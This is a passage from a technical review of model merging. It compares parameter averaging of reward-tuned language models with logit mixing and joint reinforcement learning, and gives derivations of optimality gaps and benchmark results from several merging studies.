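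| Model | Helpfulness | Complexity | Verbosity | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output mixing | 67.3 | 41.3 | 45.6 | 51.4 |
| Helpfulness expert | 66.7 | 40.8 | 44.4 | 50.7 |
| Complexity expert | 65.5 | 41.0 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Verbosity expert | 63.1 | 40.5 | 44.9 | 49.5 |
| Averaging | 65.9 | 39.5 | 41.9 | 49.1 |

The parameter average scores lower on complexity and verbosity than any of the experts. A conflict between the rewards probably doesn't explain this, because the three experts have similar scores on both. The average's scores may have moved back towards those of the starting model, but Shi and colleagues do not report that model's scores. They used only 200 prompts and report no error bars, so a difference of a point or less between two rows means little. On verbosity, the average scores at least 2.5 points below every expert, which is less likely to be due to chance.

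### Changing the parameters without changing the experts

The sign-reversal test gives the most direct evidence that averaging itself can cause a loss. Shi and colleagues tuned two T5-large models, one to give relevant answers and one to give factually correct ones. Averaging the models and mixing their outputs performed about equally well. They then reversed the signs of the query and key matrices in the last two layers of one expert. That expert still gave exactly the same answers, so output mixing was unaffected, but the averaged models' front fell noticeably behind.

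In the first half of this test, which matters as much as the second, averaging ordinary experts trained from a shared initialization lost little on these two rewards.

Shi and colleagues also tested coefficients outside the range from 0 to 1. The formula for the optimal policy still holds if some reward weights are negative, as long as all the weights sum to 1. A negative weight rewards the opposite of what the expert learned. The researchers lowered the weight on harmlessness from 0 to −4. Under output mixing, the harmlessness score fell from −8.3 to −14.9, while the answers stayed fluent. In their samples, the parameter-averaged model's answers were still coherent at a weight of −1 but consisted of only a repeated word at −2 and below.

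The local approximation gives a reason to expect this, because the error in the soup's logits is proportional to λ(1 − λ). Between the experts, where 0 ≤ λ ≤ 1, the size of this factor is at most 1/4. It is 2 at λ = −1, eight times larger, and 6 at λ = −2, 24 times larger, though the approximation probably fails by then. Extrapolation is therefore a much harsher test than averaging, and a collapse at λ = −2 is no reason to expect a large loss at λ = 0.5.

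### Captions, film reviews and image classes

Rame and colleagues made the same comparison in image captioning, with experts tuned on BLEU1 and ROUGE. Combining the two experts' predictions gave better results than averaging their parameters. They considered the comparison unfair because running both experts doubles the computation per caption, but that doesn't matter for measuring what averaging loses. Averaging and retraining had tied on the same two rewards, so output mixing may well have beaten retraining too. If so, the tie would mean that both methods fell short of the optimum by similar amounts.

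In an earlier study, *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022) tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive film reviews and another on negative ones. They added α times the difference between the two copies to the original model, once in the parameters and once in the logits. For α between 0 and 1, the positivity and perplexity of the generated text followed almost identical curves under the two methods.

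Several features of this experiment favored averaging. Rofin and colleagues used ordinary supervised training with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 steps, which probably left the copies close together. The continuations were at most 30 tokens long, which limited how much token-level differences could build up. Two policies can also have the same average positivity but assign quite different probabilities to particular texts. When the researchers averaged two small language models that shared an architecture but not a pre-training run, the result failed at basic language modelling.

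*BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) directly measures the KL divergence between parameter averages and the equal-weight logit mixture for 50 pairs of image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. A classifier makes only one choice, so averaging logits gives the exact geometric mixture, with no token-level error. The KL divergence from a parameter average to that mixture, multiplied by β, is then the optimality gap for the implicit rewards. As λ moved away from either endpoint, the parameter average at first came closer to the equal-weight mixture, but only modestly, and it remained much further away than the logit mixture with the same λ.

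They also reported accuracy, with the coefficients chosen on separate images.

| Stage of training | Single networks | Parameter average | Logit mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 60 | 90.0% | 91.3% | 92.4% |
| Epoch 250 | 95.0% | 95.2% | 95.8% |

The parameter average achieved about half of the logit mixture's improvement at epoch 60 and a quarter at epoch 250. These results are weak evidence of how large the loss is in a rewarded soup. The networks started from different random parameters, and Kiss and colleagues reordered their hidden units to match before averaging. The parameters of such networks are likely to be much further apart than those of two experts tuned from one language model. Both networks in a pair also learned the same task.

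Mixing the logits of a parameter average with those of one original network gave an accuracy of 95.85%, slightly higher than the 95.79% from mixing the two original networks. Like Wortsman and colleagues' test on unfamiliar images, this result shows that departing from the averaged logits can help on a measure other than J_w.

### Averaging a tuned model with its starting model

A developer who thinks that tuning has gone too far can average the tuned model with the model it started from. This is a rewarded soup with an unusual second expert. The starting model is exactly optimal for a reward that is zero everywhere, so putting weight λ on the tuned model and 1 − λ on the starting model gives the objective

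λ E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = λ (E_π[r] − (β/λ) KL(π‖π_ref))

The target is therefore the best policy for the same reward with a stronger KL penalty, β/λ instead of β. It is proportional to π_ref^(1−λ) π_1^λ, where π_1 is the tuned model. In the three-answer example, the first expert gives the answers probabilities proportional to (16, 1, 9). At λ = 1/2 the target is (4, 1, 3)/8, the same policy that training on the first reward with β = 2 would give.

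Liu and colleagues use this relation in DeRa, which mixes the logits of the tuned and starting models at each token, so a developer can try different penalties without retraining. A more recent method, *LAPO* (2026), uses the same kind of mixture during training.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether output mixing, the standard of comparison here, reproduces retraining. In the simplest experiment, they trained a small model to write summaries within a fixed range of lengths. Mixing the logits gave rewards and summary lengths similar to those of models retrained with the corresponding penalties.

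A more realistic experiment used T5-Large, tuned to summarise Reddit posts with a penalty of β = 0.1, and compared mixed and retrained models at penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, a larger language model, judged summaries of 1,000 posts. Mixed and retrained models had similar win rates, and with both, a penalty weaker than the original 0.1 gave better summaries. A second measure was how often a model assigned the higher average log-probability to the summary in a pair that people preferred. On this measure the two methods agreed when λ was small but diverged as λ rose above 1, where mixing extrapolates beyond the tuned model. Output mixing therefore appears to approximate retraining well when λ is between 0 and 1, at least for summaries.

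Liu and colleagues averaged the parameters of Zephyr-7b, a chat model, with those of its starting model and compared the result with logit mixing on MT-Bench, a set of conversation questions that GPT-4 grades. They conclude that averaging parameters is feasible but carries a "performance penalty" compared with logit mixing. This penalty doesn't measure the gap, because MT-Bench is neither the training reward nor J_w, and some of it may come from using the same λ for both methods.

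Zephyr's results show why a developer might want an intermediate point. Tuning had cut its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, from 36.5% to 12.7%. Retraining with twice the penalty, which is the target at λ = 1/2, raised that score to 30.0% and lowered the MT-Bench score only from 7.37 to 7.23.

### Reward plotted against KL divergence

Most of the experiments so far report only rewards or other scores. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) plotted reward against the KL divergence from the starting model, the two quantities in the objective. They tuned Gemma 7B several times on one reward, merged the resulting policies, and averaged the merged model with the starting model in different proportions. At a given KL divergence, these averages had higher reward than models from the original training runs stopped early.

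The curve also rose well above the straight line between its endpoints, because moving back towards the starting model reduced the KL divergence proportionally more than the reward. This alone does not show that the averages are near-optimal, because almost any smooth path has this property when updates are small. The gain in reward then grows in proportion to the distance from the starting model, while the KL divergence grows with the square of that distance, so going halfway back keeps about half the gain and a quarter of the divergence.

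A sharper test would use the slope of the optimal curve. The target at λ is the policy that maximises reward minus β/λ times the KL divergence. The optimal curve of reward against divergence therefore has slope β/λ, which is β at the tuned model, 2β at λ = 1/2, and steeper closer to the starting model. An experimenter could draw this curve by mixing the logits of the merged and starting models and sampling from the result. The vertical distance between that curve and the curve of averages would show how much reward averaging loses at each divergence, apart from the token-level error.

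*WARP* compares its averages with training curves, which are a weaker standard. The curves come from single runs, whereas the averages are built from a merge of at least two policies, and the results improved with more policies, up to five. Some of the advantage may therefore come from merging several runs rather than from averaging with the starting model. *WARP* also measured the KL penalty during training from a moving average of the policy instead of the fixed starting model, so no single value of β describes the merged policy. Mixing the merged policy's outputs with the starting model's is still optimal for the merged policy's implicit reward, but not necessarily for the reward that *WARP* plotted.

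*WARP* also reports that the updates from separate runs were nearly perpendicular to each other. An equal average of two perpendicular updates of the same length is about 71% as long as either one, so ordinary averaging pulls the merged model back towards its start. Ramé and colleagues found that this lowers the KL divergence and has a smaller effect on the reward. If experts for different rewards behave in the same way, a soup of them has the advantage of a lower KL divergence, which reward scores alone don't measure.

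### Estimating the gap from samples

An experimenter who has the experts can do better than compare rewards. Let V be the constant that normalises the geometric mixture, written V(∅) in the exact analysis. If the experts are optimal at the same β, then log π_w* = Σ_i w_i log π_i − log V, and putting this into the formula for the gap gives

gap(π) = β [Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i) + log V]

Since log V is never positive, leaving it out gives an upper bound:

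gap(π) ≤ β Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i)

The bound needs no reward model and no knowledge of the optimal policy. For a soup, the steps are:

1. Generate answers to held-out prompts with the averaged model, sampling from its full distribution at the normal temperature.
2. Compute the log-probability of each answer under the averaged model and under every expert.
3. Subtract the weighted mean of the experts' log-probabilities from the averaged model's, take the mean over answers, and multiply by β.

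Greedy decoding, or dropping unlikely tokens, would bias the estimate, because the answers would no longer come from the policy being tested. The experts only have to score the answers, which is much faster than generating them. Computing the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary at each token, instead of using only the sampled token, would reduce the sampling noise.

The bound is loose when the experts disagree. In the three-answer example, V is 17/26 and −log V is 0.425. The average with matching signs has a gap of 0.055, but its bound is 0.480. Even the optimal policy has a bound of 0.425. Although a small bound would prove that a soup is nearly optimal, a large one could mean only that the experts disagree.

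Comparing two policies is more informative because log V cancels. Subtracting one policy's bound from the other's gives the exact difference between their gaps, apart from sampling error. The gap of output mixing cannot be negative, so the soup's bound minus the bound of output mixing is also a lower bound on the soup's gap. Together, the two calculations confine the soup's gap to a range.

V can also be estimated from samples. Output mixing divides by a normaliser g at each token, and V is the mean product of the g's in an answer, taken over answers that output mixing generates. In the two-token example from the exact analysis, half the answers have a product of 1 and half have a product of 0.6, so V = 0.8. For answers of several hundred tokens, the products may vary so widely that a few samples dominate the mean, so this estimate would work best for short answers or for experts that mostly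 agree.

If the experts are imperfect, the same calculations give the gap for their implicit rewards, which is still the right quantity for judging the averaging step.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) comes close to this measurement for language models. It trained expert versions of Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning in five domains, including maths and coding, and measured the KL divergence between each expert and a merged model. But it generated the answers with the experts, so it estimated KL(π_i‖π) rather than KL(π‖π_i), which is the one that bounds the gap.

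The direction of the KL divergence can matter a great deal. Suppose a merged model behaves like an expert 90% of the time and gives the same nonsense answer the other 10%, and the expert gives that answer a probability of one in a billion. The expert almost never produces the nonsense answer, so KL(π_i‖π) is only about 0.11 nats. KL(π‖π_i), the direction the bound requires, is about 1.75 nats. Sampling from the merged model would reveal this kind of failure and takes no more work than sampling from the experts.

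## Experiments merging specialists from different task domains

In the experiments described so far, the rewards mostly competed over the same answers. Developers also merge experts in mathematics, coding and tool use, where each reward applies only to its own prompts. For example, coding tests score only programs. These rewards seldom conflict on a single prompt, but the experts must still share one set of parameters. According to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026), leading labs commonly train separate domain experts and then consolidate them, because training on all domains at once can cause interference.

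### The optimum for separate domains

Take a prompt x from domain i. Every other reward is zero there, so the mixed reward is w_i r_i(x, y) and the optimal policy is

π_w*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(w_i r_i(x, y)/β) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1−w_i) π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

The geometric mixture gives the same result, because an exactly optimal expert for any other domain matches π_ref on this prompt. The optimum is therefore a diluted version of expert i, which is also the target when averaging that expert with its starting model at λ = w_i.

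The dilution can be severe. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the starting model solves a problem 30% of the time, and the expert solves it 90% of the time. The expert's training multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 21. With five domains at equal reward weights, the optimum multiplies them by only 21^(1/5) ≈ 1.84, which gives a success rate of 44%.

Few developers want this, because reward weights that sum to 1 describe a trade-off, and there is little to trade off between these domains. Joint training, meaning reinforcement learning on prompts from all the domains together, doesn't aim for it either, because it normally scores each prompt with the full-strength reward for that prompt's domain. The best policy for one prompt does not depend on how often other prompts appear, so the ideal result is π_i on every prompt from domain i. The share of prompts from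 each domain affects only how close a real training run gets to that result.

For this full-strength target, the optimality gap on domain i is β KL(π‖π_i). It contains no unknown constant, so if the experts are exactly optimal, the sampling method from the previous section gives the gap itself rather than just an upper bound.

### Averaging updates or adding them

Let τ_i = θ_i − θ_0 be the update that training expert i made to the starting parameters θ_0. Most simple merges of K experts have the form

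θ_0 + c Σ_i τ_i

Setting c = 1/K gives the equal parameter average, and setting c = 1 adds the updates at full strength. Practitioners call this method task arithmetic and often choose a value of c between 1/K and 1.

If the logits are linear in the parameters and each expert matches the starting model outside its own domain, the average gives the diluted optimum and the sum gives the full expert on every domain. In a real network the logits bend. To second order, the merged model's logit differs from z(θ_0) + c Σ_i [z(θ_i) − z(θ_0)] by

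−½ c(1 − c) Σ_i τ_iᵀHτ_i + c² Σ_(i<j) τ_iᵀHτ_j

where H is again the matrix of second derivatives. At c = 1 the first sum disappears, leaving only the interactions between different experts' updates. Adding updates is therefore less reckless than it looks, even though it takes the model outside the region that averages can reach.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains*, tested both methods on Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen3-8B, with experts in maths, science, coding, instruction following and tool use. *To Mix or To Merge* used the same five domains and started from Qwen3-4B-Base after supervised training. The table gives mean scores over eight benchmarks for Wu and colleagues' models and over nine for the model in *To Mix or To Merge*. "Random expert" is the mean score of all five experts over all the benchmarks, and "own expert" is the mean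 score when each benchmark is given to the matching expert.

| Model | Before RL | Random expert | Equal average | Added updates | Own expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 48.0 | 53.0 | 53.7 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 57.0 | 58.6 | 58.7 | 63.7 | 63.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0 | 44.9 | 43.9 | 53.7 | 53.8 |

As the dilution argument predicts, the equal average does about as well as choosing an expert at random for each prompt, while adding the updates does nearly as well as choosing the right one.

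Wu and colleagues used c = 0.6. Instruction following gains little from the other domains, so it is the cleanest check of the theory. On IFBench, a test of unfamiliar instructions, the merged models kept 57% of the expert's gain at 4B and 66% at 8B, close to the 60% of the expert's update they received. The equal averages, which received 20% of the update, kept 11% and 4% of the gain. Benchmark scores need not rise in proportion to the logits, so the agreement at c = 0.6 may be partly luck.

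On the 8B model, accuracy rose with c, but so did response length. The mean response grew from 2,042 tokens at c = 0.3 to 7,334 at c = 1, passing the length of the experts' responses at about c = 0.5. The share of responses containing a reasoning trace, which the chosen mode should suppress, rose from almost zero to about 66%. If several experts have each learned to write longer answers, adding their updates applies that change several times.

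### Merging compared with joint training

*To Mix or To Merge* reports a mean score of 61.2 for joint training and 61.0 for its best parameter merge, which uses TIES. TIES drops small parameter changes and averages only those that agree in sign. The "Merging" column in the paper's main results table shows results for on-policy distillation, which trains a new model to match the experts' probabilities on answers the new model generates.

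These scores have no error bars, and five of the nine benchmarks used a single answer per question. More answers per question would not remove all the noise. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the jointly trained model beats the maths expert by about three points with 64 attempts per problem. The published scores for each problem imply a standard error of about three points in that lead, because it varies so much from one problem to the next. The experimenters also chose TIES from several merging methods by its score on the same benchmarks, which slightly favors merging.

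Wu and colleagues compared versions of merging, joint training and distillation that updated all the parameters, and found that their average scores differed by at most 1.4 points. On the 4B model, merging averaged 63.7 and joint training 62.3. On the 8B model, merging averaged 53.7 and joint training 54.6. The largest gap on a single benchmark was 8.6 points, on AIME 2025 with the 8B model, where joint training scored 45.7, merging 41.4 and distillation 37.1.

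Joint training takes less computing time when the experts don't already exist. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, it took 58% of the experts' computing time at 4B and 67% at 8B. In *To Mix or To Merge*, it took 64%, excluding distillation. When that study merged experts trained for 200 steps each, so that their total matched the 1,000 steps of joint training, the merged model scored 57.0 and the jointly trained model scored 61.2. A developer who wants one model that is good at everything needs only one joint run, so rewarded soups' saving in training runs does not apply.

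The best evidence for merging comes from a production system. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) built a 32-billion-parameter model for the Russian company T-Tech from three experts trained by reinforcement learning. They merged the experts in pairs with SLERP, which follows an arc between two networks instead of a straight line. The experts' parameters are so close together that the arc and the line should be almost the same, so the merge is effectively a parameter average with coefficients that sum to 1.

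The last column is the standard deviation over five merges of different late checkpoints. Instruction-following accuracy is in percent.

| Benchmark | Before RL | Own expert | Merge | Joint | Joint, 1.7× budget | Spread of merges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian chat | 92.5 | 95.3 | 93.9 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 0.7 |
| Company requests | 66.0 | 70.7 | 69.6 | 70.3 | 70.5 | 0.8 |
| Instruction following | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 77.0 | 78.6 | 0.3 |
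| Function calling, English | 68.6 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| Function calling, Russian | 58.2 | 66.7 | 66.0 | 60.9 | 65.3 | 0.4 |

Joint training did slightly better than the merge on the two conversational tests and clearly worse on the other three. On instruction following, it fell below its starting point. Joint training with a larger budget, starting from the general expert, came close to the merge. The spread measures only the effect of checkpoint choice, not variation between training runs or test questions, and Tsymboi and colleagues report no spread for joint training. They also used evaluations to search for merging coefficients. Still, none of this easily explains the five-point difference on Russian function calling.

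The merge kept 91% of the expert's gain on Russian function calling but only 30% on instruction following. On some tasks, an average can therefore keep a much larger share of an expert's gain than of its update, so the dilution rule is a rough guide to benchmark scores. Merging the experts in a different order, with the same coefficients, lowered some scores by more than four points. In a nearly linear merge, changing the order only changes which expert gets which coefficient, so this drop is further evidence that the choice of coefficients matters.

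### A test too small to separate the methods

McClendon (2026) used a significance test in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. McClendon trained adapters for Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent completes everyday digital tasks across simulated apps. One expert learned from the easiest tasks and another from tasks of medium difficulty, so they specialized by difficulty rather than by domain.

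On 168 test tasks, the starting model completed 6.6%, and all the trained models completed between 12% and 16%. Paired tests comparing the joint model with two merged models gave p-values of 0.66 for TIES and 1.00 for RAM+, which averages shared changes and amplifies those made by only one expert. At a success rate of 14%, a score on 168 tasks has a standard error of 2.7 points, so the tests could easily miss real differences of several points. They also found no significant difference between the individual experts and the joint model, so they could not show that merging had combined the experts' skills.

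The merges scored lower than the unmerged models on a metric that gives credit for partly completed tasks. McClendon advises against reading much into this, since the ranking differs from the ranking by completed tasks and even a single expert beat the merges. But training rewarded the agent for the fraction of each task's checks it passed, so partial credit may be closer to the training objective than the main metric is.

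### What the merged models keep

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open models, describes merging at a much larger scale. Its 375-billion-parameter model combines five experts in search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following with abstention. For most parameters, including those that only some tokens use, the developers average each change only over the experts that made it. A plain average would shrink a change made by one expert to one-fifth of its size. For the matrices that every token uses, they choose coefficients that approximately preserve the full strength of each expert's own change without counting shared changes twice.

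| Benchmark | Before RL | Own expert | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| τ³-Banking (tool use) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |

The merged model kept 65% of the gain on banking and 89% on expert questions, and it exceeded the full gain on the other three. It also improved from 37.8 to 46.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal and had no specialist. The table has no error bars. The evaluation used one answer to each of IFBench's 300 prompts, so each IFBench score has a standard error of nearly three points. *K2-Horizon* reports no jointly trained model for comparison.

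When a merged model outscores an expert in that expert's own domain, the other experts seem to have helped. Wu and colleagues measured this transfer directly. Training on maths raised the score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, by about as much as training on science did. Training on instruction following lowered the 4B model's tool-use score by 9.8 points. The assumption in the derivation above, that each expert matches the reference outside its own domain, therefore does not always hold.

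*To Mix or To Merge* tried to predict transfer from the KL divergence between each expert and the merged model. On maths prompts, the coding expert was close to the merged model, and merging just the maths and coding experts raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3. On coding prompts, the maths expert was not close, and the same combination of domains lowered one coding score from 65.0 to 60.4. The pattern is suggestive, but it depends on defining "close" with a cutoff of 0.02 nats above the matching expert's divergence, and the paper acknowledges that the choice of cutoff needs more work. These divergences are also measured in the opposite direction to the one that determines the gap, as the previous section explained.

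### Nearly perpendicular updates

Experts' updates point in almost unrelated directions. McClendon reports a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 between the two AppWorld experts, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Random adapters of the same shape had a lower similarity, so the small overlap reflects learning. In one middle layer, Wu and colleagues found a cosine similarity of at most 0.051 between the maths and science experts, and at most 0.0023 in absolute value for any pair involving instruction following or tool use.

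Perpendicular updates can still interfere, because the error formula contains τ_iᵀHτ_j rather than τ_iᵀτ_j. The first can be large when the second is zero, unless the network's curvature is the same in every direction. An update can also change behavior on another domain without any merging. The instruction-following expert lost 9.8 points on tool use, even though its update was almost perpendicular to the tool-use expert's. That loss did not carry over to the merged 4B model, which scored 71.8 on the same benchmark, close to the tool-use expert's 72.2.

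### Which experts had a KL penalty

Tsymboi and colleagues are the only group here to report a KL coefficient. They raised it from 0.001 to 0.01 for the general expert. With the weaker penalty, tests on an 8B model showed that quality stagnated while the reward kept rising, and the expert got worse on the other experts' domains, which harmed the merge. As the theory predicts, a stronger penalty helps by keeping the updates small and by keeping each expert near the reference on prompts from the other experts' domains.

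*K2-Horizon* states that its experts had no KL regularisation. McClendon's training objective has no KL term, and neither Wu and colleagues nor *To Mix or To Merge* lists a coefficient among the training settings. Without a KL penalty, the geometric-mixture result does not apply to the rewards used in training. The experts may not contain enough information to determine the best compromise, as the exact analysis showed. The dilution is also no longer justified, because multiplying a reward by w_i doesn't change which policies maximise it. These studies can show whether merging preserves skills, but they do not test the formula for π_w*.

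### What equal benchmark averages leave open

Even with a penalty, equal averages would not show that a merge is near-optimal, because gains in one domain can offset losses in another. Wu and colleagues' 4B merge scores only 0.2 points below the matching experts on average, but it is 8.0 points below them on IFBench and 3.2 above them on AIME 2026.

A difference in success rates does place a lower limit on the gap. If a merged model succeeds at a rate q and the exactly optimal expert at a rate p on the same prompts, then

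KL(π‖π_i) ≥ q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log[(1 − q)/(1 − p)]

For the IFBench scores of 41.0% and 49.0%, the right-hand side is only 0.013 nats. If those experts had been optimal under a KL penalty and the scores had come from ordinary sampling, the gap would have been at least 0.013β. When the two rates are equal, the lower limit is zero. Success rates strictly between 0% and 100% give no upper limit, because two models can solve the same fraction of problems with completely different answers.

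In *To Mix or To Merge*, the parameter merge and the jointly trained model had almost the same benchmark average but differed widely in how well they judged whether their own reasoning supported a correct answer. Their mean scores on this task were 82.3 and 58.1 respectively, compared with 83.3 before reinforcement learning. Part of the drop may come from formatting, since the experimenters counted a missing verdict as a negative one.

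## Experiments that change the training or the merging to narrow the gap

Several research groups have tried to improve on plain averaging. Some change how they train the experts, some change how they combine the parameters, and one trains the merged model further. Each remedy targets one cause of the gap, so its results help show how much that cause matters.

### Training the experts closer together

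The loss from bending logits grows with the fourth power of the distance between the experts, so an obvious remedy is to bring them closer. Xie and colleagues do this by training every expert on a mixture of all the rewards. They call the resulting models backbones. For n rewards, the method has three steps:

1. Choose a number b between 1/n and 1. Train backbone i with weight b on reward i and q = (1 − b)/(n − 1) on each of the others.
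2. Put these weights in a matrix B, with one row for each backbone. Each row is the previous one shifted by one place, which makes B a circulant matrix.
3. For a user with reward weights w, average the backbones with the coefficients λ = B⁻¹w.

Because B contains only two different numbers, the last step reduces to λ_i = (w_i − q)/(b − q), and the coefficients always sum to 1. With two rewards and b = 0.8, a user with weights (0.7, 0.3) gets λ = (0.83, 0.17). A user who wants only the first reward gets (1.33, −0.33), so the merge subtracts part of the second backbone.

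If the backbones are exactly optimal at the same KL penalty, their geometric mixture with exponents λ is the optimal policy π_w* for the user's weights. The same is true of ordinary experts with exponents w. Switching to backbones therefore has no advantage when the experts are optimal and the mixture is exact, so any benefit must come from easier averaging or better training.

The local approximation shows how averaging benefits. Take two rewards, and let w be the weight on the second. While updates are small, the backbones are only 2b − 1 times as far apart as ordinary experts, and the error in the averaged model's logits becomes

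−½ (b − w)(w − 1 + b) δᵀHδ

where δ is still the difference between the ordinary experts. Setting b = 1 recovers the ordinary soup's error. For smaller b, the error is zero at the two mixtures the backbones were trained on, and it grows towards the ends of the range. The table shows what this does to the optimality gap. The first two columns of results are percentages of the ordinary soup's gap at equal weights, and the last is a percentage of its average gap over users whose weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

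| b | Equal weights | One reward only | Average user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary soup) | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 13% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 13% | 41% | 17% |
| 0.7 | 3% | 71% | 22% |
| 0.6 | 0.2% | 92% | 33% |

The average is lowest at b ≈ 0.79, where it is one sixth of the ordinary soup's average. In Xie and colleagues' quadratic example, setting b = 0.8 cuts the loss at equal weights from 0.900 to 0.063, but raises the loss for a user who wants only the first reward from 0 to 0.498.

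A small b also magnifies training noise. If each backbone has an independent random error, the merged model for a user who wants only one reward has 1.9 times the error variance of a single backbone when b = 0.8, and 13 times when b = 0.6.

Xie and colleagues choose b from short training runs. In the local approximation, the best b does not depend on how far apart the experts are, which supports using short runs. They also tested setting λ = w instead of inverting the matrix. In theory, this narrows the range of compromises. At b = 0.8, for example, a user who asks for a weight of 0.9 gets the model for a weight of 0.74.

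They report better trade-offs than rewarded soups give, but their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new training rewards because the merged models also receive an extrapolation step. That step can raise rewards while increasing the KL divergence, even if the averaging is no better. One of the comparisons with retraining uses fronts of only two or three retrained models, too few to show how much of the gap remains.

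### Adding a model trained on the mixed reward

Adding a model between the experts also shortens the distances. As described earlier, Rame and colleagues improved their captioning front by including a model trained on equal parts of the two rewards.

Under the local approximation, averaging only neighboring models reduces the average gap to a sixteenth of its original size, because each pair is half as far apart as the original experts. This requires training one more model. Using two backbones can only reduce the average gap to a sixth. Adding a model also keeps the original experts available for users who want a single reward.

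The captioning result fits this prediction, but the third model's own training noise and chance of finding better parameters could also explain it. An experimenter could separate these effects by training the third model on one of the original rewards instead of the mixture.

### Training the experts to be averaged

Ordinary training never evaluates the averaged models that users will run. In 2024, Wang and colleagues introduced Conditional Language Policy (CLP), which trains one model for many reward weights. One version puts the reward weights in the prompt, and another uses them to combine sets of parameters. At each training step, both versions also use the same weights to compute the mixed reward.

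The version that combines parameters is trained to maximize the mean of J_w(Σ_i w_i θ_i) over the reward weights drawn during training. Separately trained experts are one possible choice of θ_1, …, θ_n, so the best joint choice does at least as well on average. It can still do worse for some users, because training can give up some performance at the ends of the range of weights to improve the middle.

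Parameter averaging falls short because the averaged model's logits follow an approximately parabolic curve as w changes, while the optimal logits follow a straight line. Ordinary experts match the optimum at the two ends. Joint training can shift the endpoints to fit the whole range, but this alone cannot reduce the average gap below a sixth of the ordinary soup's, a level that backbones with b ≈ 0.79 already reach. To do better, joint training must find parameters where the logits curve less.

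Karouzos and Aletras tested the prompt version of CLP on Qwen3.5-9B, using the helpfulness and harmlessness task. It reached a hypervolume of 0.776, compared with 0.743 for ordinary parameter averages. But changing the requested weights moved its mean helpfulness score by only 0.30 and its harmlessness score by 0.38, so users had little control over its behavior. This version does not average parameters, so its results cannot show whether training on averages improves the merged model. LambdaMix trains on averages and responds much better to the requested weights, but its control experiments suggest that much of its higher hypervolume comes from something other than training on averages.

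### Choosing coefficients from the models' outputs

The remaining methods keep the original experts. Most simple merges choose coefficients without checking the merged model's behaviour, but a developer can choose them by comparing its output probabilities with those of the experts. The right measure for this comparison is Σ_i w_i KL(π‖π_i). By the formula for estimating the gap from samples, it equals KL(π‖π_w*) plus a constant, so the geometric mixture π_w* minimises it.

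Reversing the divergence changes the optimal policy to the arithmetic mixture m = Σ_i w_i π_i, which picks expert i with probability w_i and samples from it. This follows because Σ_i w_i KL(π_i‖π) equals −Σ_y m(y) log π(y) up to terms that do not involve π, and this expression is minimized at π = m.

A third choice is the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which averages the KL divergences from each of two distributions to their midpoint. The table gives the best policy under each measure for the three-answer example with equal reward weights.

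| Measure to minimise | Probability of C | Optimality gap |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the policy to the experts | 53% | 0 |
| JS between the policy and the experts | 40% | 0.032 |
| KL from the experts to the policy | 35% | 0.068 |

*DivMerge* (Touayouch, Fosse and colleagues, 2025) chooses merging coefficients by minimizing JS divergence by default, and also tests KL divergence from the experts to the merged model. When experts disagree on the same prompt, neither measure gives the geometric mixture, as KL in the opposite direction would. But DivMerge compares each expert with the merged model only on that expert's own task. A merge that matched every expert on that expert's prompts would have zero divergence under all three measures, so the choice of measure matters only when no merge can do this.

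The method starts from the shared model and adds each expert's update, multiplied by a coefficient. It generates answers with each expert, always taking the most likely token, then adjusts the coefficients by gradient descent to bring the merged model's next-token probabilities closer to the expert's. The coefficients need not sum to 1. One version uses one coefficient per expert, and another uses one per expert per layer.

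Touayouch and colleagues tested it on seven classification tasks with Qwen2.5-0.5B and four text-generation tasks with T5-Base. The experts came from supervised fine-tuning. The scores below are for merging all the experts, given as a percentage of the matching expert's score and averaged over tasks.

| Merge | Seven classification tasks | Four generation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 60.5 | 53.4 |
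| TIES | 68.4 | 56.4 |
| One coefficient per expert, KL | 83.5 | 87.5 |
| One coefficient per expert, JS | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| One coefficient per layer, KL | 92.5 | 95.0 |
| One coefficient per layer, JS | 93.1 | 97.4 |

On the classification tasks, fitting one coefficient per expert removes 61% of the equal average's shortfall, and fitting one per layer removes another 21%. The first improvement is probably due in part to scale, because an equal average of seven experts contains only a seventh of each update, as in the merges of domain specialists, and DivMerge can use more. The second improvement is better evidence that a single coefficient per expert is too restrictive.

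The results for two experts are less clear because the paper's tables are inconsistent. On pairs of classification tasks, the equal average scores 88.5% in one table and 93.9% in another. The layer-by-layer JS merge scores about 99% in both, which leaves little to gain by that measure.

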